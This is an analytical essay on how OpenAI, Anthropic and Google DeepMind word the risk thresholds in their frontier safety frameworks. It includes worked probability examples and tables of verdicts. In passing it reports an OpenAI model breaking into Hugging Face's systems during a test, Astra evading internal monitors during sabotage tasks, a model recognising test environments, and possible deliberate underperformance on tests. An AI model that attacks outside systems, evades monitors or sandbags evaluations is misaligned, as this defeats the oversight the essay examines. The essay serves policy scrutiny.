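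OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and the framework doesn't clearly state whether the halt applies when OpenAI merely suspects this. One passage requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, but it doesn't mention a halt. By the time OpenAI confirmed the finding, it had new controls in place. The instruction to halt also requires OpenAI only to have *specified* adequate safeguards, so the company can end a halt by writing a standard.

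It's less clear when OpenAI wrote a Critical standard. Version 2 gives detailed examples only for the High level. The August announcements list measures such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model, but OpenAI didn't present them as the Critical standard. It came closest on 1 September, when it wrote that safeguards at this level must "robustly prevent" malicious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. "Robustly" and "rapidly" are more magnitude words. If that was the standard, OpenAI had continued some development of Astra for over three weeks without it, and restarted the large training run four days before publishing it.

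OpenAI also missed its own deadline for updating the framework. In version 2, it expected to do so before any of its models reached Critical, but it only announced that it would "evolve" the document on 18 August, when Astra had probably already reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains its safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework itself, so there is no revised wording to compare.

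The September document proposes requiring OpenAI to document the case for safety before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind other dangerous industries use. Under "cannot rule out", nothing stops until someone raises a suspicion, whereas this rule would stop training unless someone had made a good enough argument for continuing, though "good enough" would still need a definition.

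### Did "cannot rule out" force OpenAI to act?

OpenAI tightened security 25 days before it was ready to state that Astra met the threshold. The early results were inconclusive, and OpenAI could easily have used that as a reason to wait. If it had waited for proof, it might have continued training under weaker controls a model capable of breaking out of well-defended systems. To act early, OpenAI delayed research and added monitoring that it estimates uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

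The framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. This is a weaker rule than acting whenever the company "cannot rule out" that a model has reached one. "Appears likely" is a probability phrase, and a committee that put the chance at 20% could have decided that the rule didn't apply. OpenAI chose to use the more cautious standard itself, citing its handling of biology in 2025 as a precedent. A precedent can put pressure on a company, but OpenAI could drop the standard without changing the framework.

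A security failure also makes it hard to say how much the wording mattered. Shortly before the Astra finding, another unreleased OpenAI model, without Astra's involvement, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it connected the two-week training pause specifically to the break-in. So at least some of the restraint would probably have happened under any wording. The measures that OpenAI attributes most clearly to the Astra finding are the pause in non-compliant Astra work and the extra monitoring of Astra.

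The concrete parts of the Critical definition may have constrained OpenAI more than its likelihood words did. After Astra had built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system without help, OpenAI would have found it awkward to argue that Astra was nowhere near a threshold describing almost exactly that. Outsiders can also check much of this evidence, at least in outline, whereas on 7 August they had only OpenAI's word that it couldn't rule something out.

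The decision to release Astra had no comparable reference point. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It did have evidence for the second claim. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried 56% of the time. Four outside companies also failed to find a serious way around Astra's safeguards.

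On the other side, OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage, and that the company's own searches had found new ways of getting help with attacks, which it then worked to block. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, and other safeguards might catch many of the remaining requests. On this evidence, a committee applying the framework correctly could reasonably have approved the release, or could have held the model back for months and asked for a refusal rate of 99% or for monitors that Astra couldn't evade.

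## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: "significantly", "plausible" and "strong argument"

Anthropic revises its framework much more often than OpenAI, which made its Astra decisions under a text from April 2025. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so readers can see which likelihood words it dropped and what replaced them. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. It was probably still current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August.

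### The words in the thresholds

Version 3.4 of the policy has four thresholds. After several attempts, Anthropic reached fairly exact wording for the thresholds on new kinds of chemical or biological weapon and on automated AI research. The thresholds on known chemical or biological weapons and on misaligned AI still depend on ordinary likelihood words.

Anthropic's test for known weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic describes these people (someone with an undergraduate science degree, for example) but does not define how much help is significant. It also gives no baseline for comparison, whereas OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021.

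The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on goals its developer didn't intend, covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. These systems cross it when "it is plausible" that they "could" carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. "Plausible" and "could" both express possibility, so using them together hardly narrows the threshold. "Substantially higher odds" describes a magnitude and is hard to apply, because the judge has to estimate how much an act of sabotage today would raise the chance of a disaster years from now. "Irreversibly" is more useful, because Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, and a company can test whether a model can get a bad change past its monitors.

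Anthropic expects the case for safety to be fairly simple while this risk is "merely plausible", and more thorough as the risk "becomes harder to rule out". In ordinary English, a plausible risk is already one that nobody has ruled out. Anthropic presumably means that a more probable risk requires more evidence, but it doesn't say when a simple case stops being enough.

### What a "strong argument" has to show

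For each threshold, Anthropic also describes what any leading developer should be able to show once a model crosses it. For known weapons, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the developer's products or stealing the model. For new weapons, the argument has to cover "threat actors" in general.

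This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that has barely tested its filters would fail Anthropic's standard because it has no strong argument that the risk hasn't gone up. If the rule instead prohibited making attacks significantly more likely, a critic would have to show that the risk had gone up.

But the standard depends on two quantities that Anthropic leaves open. If *s* is the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe that counts as significant, and *c* is the confidence that makes an argument strong, the developer has to show that:

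P(increase < *s*) ≥ *c*

Two reviewers can both apply Anthropic's words correctly and still disagree about whether to accept the same argument. Suppose the evidence justifies exactly 90% confidence that a model raises the chance of an attack by less than half. A reviewer who objects only if the chance at least doubles, and wants 80% confidence, will accept the argument, while one who objects to an increase of a tenth, and wants 95% confidence, will reject it.

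Under the standard for automated AI research, the developer should argue that its models don't have dangerous goals or are "otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". On the American intelligence scale, "unlikely" means 20–45%, and Anthropic surely wouldn't accept a 30% chance of catastrophe. Even well-resourced attackers should also be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). An attacker who succeeds one time in ten isn't reliable, but a single success might be enough to cause serious harm.

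Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet all these standards. It presents them as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone, but it expects to meet the ones for known weapons and misaligned AI anyway.

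Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. A demanding reading of "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" makes the company less cautious, because it then has to delay less often.

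### Ruling a threshold out

Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the level of scaling at which they might become dangerous. Later versions use a word instead of a number. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the buffer with a requirement for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Anthropic explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. The old buffer hadn't constrained Anthropic much. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in one area it hadn't explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions.

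"Sufficiently far" is vague, but the rule required stronger safeguards when Anthropic was uncertain whether a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied the safeguards because, unlike with earlier models, it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI did much the same in biology that year, though no rule required it to.

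Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, had just made the safeguards easier to satisfy. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. That seems reasonable, but the change shows that a strict trigger doesn't guarantee strict safeguards.

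In May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the threshold as crossed. It handled the same uncertainty over AI research differently in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a similar document anyway, a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

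### What Anthropic changed between 2.2 and 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) corrected parts of it in April. These are the main changes, with the 2025 thresholds as Anthropic's changelog describes them:

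| Criterion | 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall limit | Risks "below acceptable levels" | "Strong argument" for each threshold | Same |
| New weapons | "Substantially uplift" state weapons programmes with moderate resources | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| AI research | "Dramatic acceleration" in scaling | Double the expected rate of progress, in a trend that "could lead" to more acceleration | Double both the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate, in a trend that "seems likely to lead" to more acceleration |

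Anthropic first stated the overall limit with the word "acceptable", which sets a standard of conduct, and later replaced that word with a requirement for an argument. For new weapons, it swapped one word for magnitude for another, then dropped the second and described a task instead. For AI research, it added a measurable quantity but kept several likelihood words around it.

### Replacing one of a few hundred specialists

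Under the definition used since May 2026, a model crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing them. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. With the model, this team "could" design, test, produce and spread a weapon. With only the best AI models of 2023, it would have had to recruit one of a small number (hundreds, for example) of world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

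This greatly improves agreement between judges, because they now know whom the model is helping, what it has to replace and what to compare it with. It should also help with stability, because the 2023 baseline does not change as newer models come out. And it excludes a model that only speeds up work the team could already do.

That exclusion also prompts the main objection to the new wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. A model might let a hundred mediocre teams each try ten times as many designs without giving any of them the judgment of a leading specialist. A committee could have called this significant help under the April wording, but would have a hard time counting it under the new one. However, the new threshold covers smaller disasters, since the April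 version required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

"Could" still does not specify a success rate. If the team would succeed once in 20 attempts, one judge might say that it could do the job, and another that the model was no substitute for an expert. Nobody can settle this with a full trial, since that would mean building and releasing a weapon. Judges have to infer the answer from tests of separate steps, and outsiders can check their judgment only as far as Anthropic publishes those tests.

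### Doubling the rate of progress

In version 3.0, the threshold for AI research referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. These can differ, because twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress. In April, Anthropic explained that it had meant the rate at which models improve.

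It also added a worked example. If the computing power used for a model grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scaleup in one year. Without the example, a reader could easily have doubled nine to get 18 and judged the threshold met much too early. An 18-fold scaleup is only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because 9 to the power of 1.3 is about 17.

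In version 3.4, a doubled rate meets the criterion only if it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and not to other factors such as more staff or computing power. "Plausible" is less of a problem here than in most criteria, because judges consider it only after finding a doubling. It also makes the trigger more cautious, since Anthropic doesn't have to prove what caused the change before it acts. But, as in OpenAI's framework, the word will rarely exclude anything.

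The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. Progress must now be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, as well as double the rate it would expect without such help. The revision also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead", replacing a possibility phrase with a probability phrase. This is better for ruling cases out, but it also makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic wanted to exclude the case where AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate stays flat, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

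Anthropic's August risk report presented a close case under the new wording. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the revision. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had access to the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. With Anthropic's ninefold example as the baseline, that would be a scaleup of about 76 instead of 81.

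| Date (2026) | Who | Verdict on the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public risk report | Acceleration "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Anthropic, amended share prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | "Plausible" that models had crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic, safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
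| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment | "We have met this threshold", judging by expected progress |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the "plausible" verdict, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. They were using "plausible" for something they thought had less than an even chance. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausible we do exceed this factor" can therefore describe the same estimate, but the public version sounded much more settled than the private one. A stated probability, such as 35%, would have given both sets of readers the same information.

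The number helped with agreement, because everyone was at least arguing about the same quantity, but that quantity was still hard to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration as about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) With a ninefold baseline, that range runs from a 17-fold scaleup to a 729-fold one. AP (2026) led its coverage with the simpler message that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

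The record on stability is poor so far. Anthropic used three wordings between February and July. The threshold also lets it "observe or expect" a doubling, and the November verdict rests on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because the research behind a trend has already happened by the time the trend shows up in test results. But two committees with identical measurements could disagree because one was more optimistic about next year's models.

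Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the November filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

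Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and published reports with outside review, but doesn't by itself commit the company to stop. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.1 of the policy had stated explicitly that Anthropic could take such steps even when the policy didn't require them.

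### "Very low" and "low" in the Risk Reports

Since version 3.0, the policy has required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic wrote that these reports "quantify risk", but it states its main conclusions in words. In an earlier pilot report on sabotage, described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". It explained this vague phrase by using another vague word twice, saying that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes.

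| Report | Risk | Anthropic's rating | Outside reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | The report doesn't adequately support this |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed, but the models may have crossed the threshold |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low, up from very low | Questioned the method, but agreed that the risk was low |

The February verdict comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It is a criticism of Anthropic's argument, and the risk itself could still have been very low. The October review of the misalignment rating is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no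 redactions. The table's summary of their verdict comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

METR's agreement that the risk was low is reassuring, but it would mean more if "low" had a range. Kent's board also agreed on "serious possibility", though its members meant different odds by it. According to Mowshowitz, the August report treats misalignment risk as the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent, so "low" combines the probability of a catastrophe with its severity. A 1% chance of a million deaths is an expected 10,000 deaths, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would call that low.

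The change from "very low" to "low" is also ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic finds that its claims imply a very low risk but chooses "low" out of "an abundance of caution", because its uncertainty has grown. Intelligence agencies try to state likelihood and confidence separately to avoid mixing them in this way. Still, greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose Anthropic's analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 5%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times the original estimate.

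Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims in a heading that severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, the report calls it "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Whether these claims together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap.

For example, let "unlikely" mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and suppose that each argument would bring someone who started at 50% to that figure. If the arguments are independent, their odds multiply:

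0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a chance of just under 2%. If all four depend on the same assumption, they add little to the strongest one, and the chance stays near 20%. They do seem to share one. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic itself admits many of its claims would fail if models were better at hiding their behaviour than it believes.

A rating can also be wrong because the facts behind it are wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's weapons filters, disclosed in August. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), notes that Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known weapons. A fixed scale wouldn't have prevented that error, but it would have shown how much difference the missing filters made.

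### Flexibility and its critics

Anthropic leaves room for judgment because it doesn't think anyone can yet specify in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will be enough. It found fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid". It also found that its first policy, which required testing every three months, led staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests. Tests chosen in advance might also miss a new risk or be stricter than the danger justifies.

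Critics reply that this flexibility removed the commitments that mattered most. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. According to Mowshowitz's summary of their exchange, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised version 3 for dropping promises to slow or stop unilaterally, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the changes were necessary for flexibility.

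Mowshowitz would allow Anthropic to loosen a rule when it has good evidence, since a company that could never do so would avoid strict rules. But he wants Anthropic to honour a threshold as written even when it thinks a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. He expects companies to adjust a threshold that a harmless model crosses, and to treat a dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't.

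Anthropic's record supports both sides. It applied ASL-3 safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary, and in November it declared the AI research threshold met on the basis of a forecast. A rigid rule might have let it wait in both cases. But it also raised that threshold in July, when its own estimates were close to it. Its reason was coherent, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid declaring the threshold met, which it did four months later anyway. It could still have kept the April wording for the August report and changed it afterwards. If the models had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to do some extra security work and get an outside review, a small burden compared with the benefit of showing that it follows its own rules when they are inconvenient.

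## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: "could reasonably" and "very unlikely"

In September 2025, Google DeepMind also reworded a threshold after one of its models had come close to it. It revised its framework again on 17 April 2026. That version, 3.1, appears to be current, since *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card (a short summary of how a company built and tested a model) from September 2026, still called it the latest.

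Version 3.1 has two tiers of threshold. Critical Capability Levels concern "severe" harm. Tracked Capability Levels, which were new in April, concern "significant" harm.

### "Could reasonably result in large scale harm"

Google DeepMind uses this phrase for only one kind of risk, harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to change what other people believe and do. It describes weapons and cyberattacks without a similar qualification, presumably because nobody doubts they can do great damage.

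"Could" alone would cover almost any story, such as a chatbot talking a general into starting a war. "Reasonably" is meant to exclude far-fetched stories, and it probably excludes some. But judges may disagree about what makes a story far-fetched. One might mean that the harm is too improbable, and another that too many people would have to make bad choices along the way for the model to be responsible. Suppose a model persuades one in 200 of its ten million users to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The first judge would count this, because harm to some of those 50,000 people is almost certain, but the second might not, because each of them made their own decision.

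The threshold itself omits "could". A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, "reasonably resulting in" additional expected harm. This seems to require that harm would follow, not just that it might. Google DeepMind may not have intended the difference, since it calls the definition exploratory. "Systematically" is the most useful word because it excludes a single striking anecdote and researchers can test for it in studies with human participants.

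### Significant and severe harm

The glossary separates the two tiers by the size of the harm, not its likelihood. In both, a model "may pose heightened risk", but the harm is "severe" at a critical level and "significant but not severe" at a tracked level. Google DeepMind doesn't define either size, whereas OpenAI puts figures on severe harm. A committee could put an attack that killed 300 people in either tier. The choice matters because a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, while a tracked level requires only a "proportionate" response.

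*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the new tier but asks for a clearer distinction. It treats the size of the harm as the only difference between the two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the wording about chance also differs. The tracked level requires a "material risk" of attacks, while the critical level requires "additional expected harm". If these terms are taken literally, a model that causes a tiny increase in the chance of an enormous attack could reach the critical level without reaching the tracked level.

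### "Additional expected harm at severe scale"

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so very different risks can count the same. If a model raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000, it adds 100 expected deaths. A model that raises the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 1 in 10 also adds 100. Google DeepMind uses this measure in its critical capability levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but it doesn't say how much added harm is enough to reach those levels.

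It's also unclear what "at severe scale" describes. Suppose "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths. If the *expected* harm has to be severe, neither of these models reaches the threshold. If only the attack has to be severe, both models reach it, and so does a model that raises the chance of such an attack by one in a billion. The company must have some minimum increase in mind, but readers have to guess what it is.

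Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes making numerical estimates of the harm from CBRN scenarios using published research, case studies and expert surveys. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain", and the company uses them to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. The company doesn't attempt such estimates for automated AI research, where it has no historical data.

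The phrase still improves on an earlier definition, which the AI Agent Index quotes in its entry on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That definition required a model to "significantly assist" a poorly resourced person, giving them a "substantial increase in ability" to cause mass casualties. It measured ability but ignored how likely anyone was to use it, the weakness Koessler and colleagues had identified in capability thresholds. The current definition also guards against risk creep by using a world without generative AI as a fixed baseline.

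The change did make verdicts harder to compare over time. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, as a warning that a model may soon reach it. These are its CBRN verdicts on three models:

| Model | Framework | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Before the September 2025 revision | Reached | At first "could not rule out", later cleared |
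| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.0 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.1 | Reached | Ruled out "with reasonable confidence" |

Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously less capable than Deep Think. It did notably better on a test of planning gene-cloning experiments and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind explains the more lenient verdict by saying that the revised framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may well be true, but the verdict changed because the standard did, which is a failure of stability even if the new standard is better.

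### The verdict on Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) applies version 3.1 of the framework and concludes that the model hasn't reached any tracked or critical level.

| Threshold | Evidence in the model card | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Strong on some theory, but lacked the expert detail needed to complete the main attack scenarios | Ruled out "with reasonable confidence" |
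| CBRN, critical | Modest help beyond what the web offers, though some experts got accurate, usable information for the whole of both scenarios tested | Ruled out "with reasonable confidence", alert threshold reached |
| Cyberattacks, critical | No scores | Not reached, alert threshold reached |
| Manipulation, critical | Some influence on people's beliefs in one-to-one conversations | Below the alert threshold |
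| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Could tell when it was in a test, but couldn't get around the test's restrictions | Not reached |
| AI research, critical | Completed single coding tasks, but couldn't link them into a research project without help | Below the alert threshold |

The critical CBRN verdict was the closest call for which the card gives evidence. Google DeepMind ruled the level out because the average scores were modest and because experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. The second reason is a good one, because the threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, and most of them wouldn't know how to steer the model. But a group with medium resources might be able to recruit a scientist who did.

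The average is less convincing because an attack needs only one success. If two experts out of ten get everything they need and the other eight get very little, the average will still be modest. A committee that looked at the best results could have decided it couldn't rule the level out. The rule in the Gemini 3 Pro report would then have required the company to label the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (its abbreviation for a critical level) and choose safeguards accordingly. "Reasonable confidence" doesn't settle the matter because, like Anthropic's "strong argument", it doesn't specify how much confidence is required.

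The two CBRN verdicts are also hard to reconcile. Tracked levels are meant to cover risks that appear at lower levels of ability. Yet Google DeepMind ruled out the tracked level for Gemini 3.7 Flash, even though the model was close enough to the critical level above it to set off the alert. The two levels may use different attack scenarios, in which case a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the discrepancy in the card.

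The evidence for ruling out the cyber threshold is stronger, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older test but completed none of the 13 in a newer one from start to finish. A result like this can justify writing "not reached", but that verdict would be hard to defend if a model solved most of the newer challenges.

The verdicts probably had little effect on whether Gemini 3.7 Flash had safeguards. Google DeepMind released the model with updated protections against CBRN and cyber misuse, and had also kept CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro, which was below the alert threshold. Reaching a critical level would have added a safety case and a recommended level of security against theft.

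The company then relied on the same assessment for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it found no "meaningful new capabilities" or material increases in performance. "Meaningful" is as vague here as in OpenAI's framework. But under version 3.1 of the framework, the company compares each updated model with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a new assessment.

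### "Very unlikely"

Only one of Google DeepMind's rules, which concerns misaligned AI, uses an ordinary probability word to decide whether the company may go ahead. The rule applies to models that reach the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning they can evade basic oversight and work out how people are using them. Before releasing such a model, or using it internally for high-risk work, the company has to find the remaining risk acceptable. It can do so by judging either that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) that misalignment would need to create a "material risk of significant harm". Security against theft must be adequate in both cases. Further development doesn't require either judgment.

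American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5–20%, and the UN climate panel uses it for anything below 10%. Even 10% would be alarming in a release decision. All copies of a model share the same tendencies, so a 10% chance means a one-in-ten chance that every copy has the dangerous tendencies, not that one conversation in ten goes wrong. If a company released ten unrelated models, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Google DeepMind surely wants a much lower figure, but a committee member who put the chance at 10% could approve the release without misusing the phrase.

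"Very unlikely" rules out more than "could reasonably" does, because some obtainable evidence would count heavily against it. If testers caught a model secretly sabotaging its developers' work without being instructed to, the company would struggle to call such tendencies very unlikely.

Clean test results are weaker evidence for the judgment than a bad result is against it, especially if the model can tell that it is in a test. Suppose a committee starts with a 20% chance that a model has dangerous tendencies. A safe model always passes the tests. If a dangerous one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance to:

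(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2%

But if a dangerous model would recognise the tests and pass them 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%. On the American scale, that would still count as "very unlikely".

This is a realistic worry, because Gemini 3.7 Flash could already recognise test environments. Google DeepMind didn't need the "very unlikely" rule for that model, which fell short of the tracked level, but it has since looked for the sort of evidence it would need to apply the rule. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a more powerful model, assesses whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions, and has a section on whether it recognises the CBRN tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

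### "Acceptable" and "proportionate"

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model can be released only if its risk is judged "acceptable". A model below all the thresholds counts as acceptable automatically. For a model above one, the company judges whether safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". The glossary refers readers to the thresholds for what is acceptable, but the thresholds describe when a model becomes dangerous, not how much danger may remain. A safety case doesn't specify that amount either, because the company defines it as an argument that the risk is acceptable.

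The framework lists what the company may consider, such as how well the safeguards work, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, the company can conclude that its own release adds little risk. So the company uses a fixed baseline in its thresholds but a changing one when it decides whether to release a model, much as OpenAI does.

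Whether a safeguard is "proportionate" depends partly on its drawbacks, and Google DeepMind is fairly open about how it weighs these for security, so outsiders can see its choices and disagree with them. It recommends a moderate level of protection against theft for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, arguing that automated defences make the harm to innovation from anything stronger "likely not warranted". For models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, it recommends much stronger security despite that harm. The company can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) outweigh the risks.

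The size of a release matters too, because a model can be acceptable to release to a few users but not to everyone. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now and giving only limited access. Restricting access in this way reduces the risk without changing the model or the wording of a criterion.

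It's hard to check who makes these judgments. OpenAI and Anthropic specify which executives make the final decision, while Google DeepMind assigns it to "the appropriate governance function". In their critique, the GovAI team member points out that Google DeepMind doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. If one team found a risk acceptable and another didn't, outsiders might see only the published verdict.

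## What "significant uplift" has meant in trials

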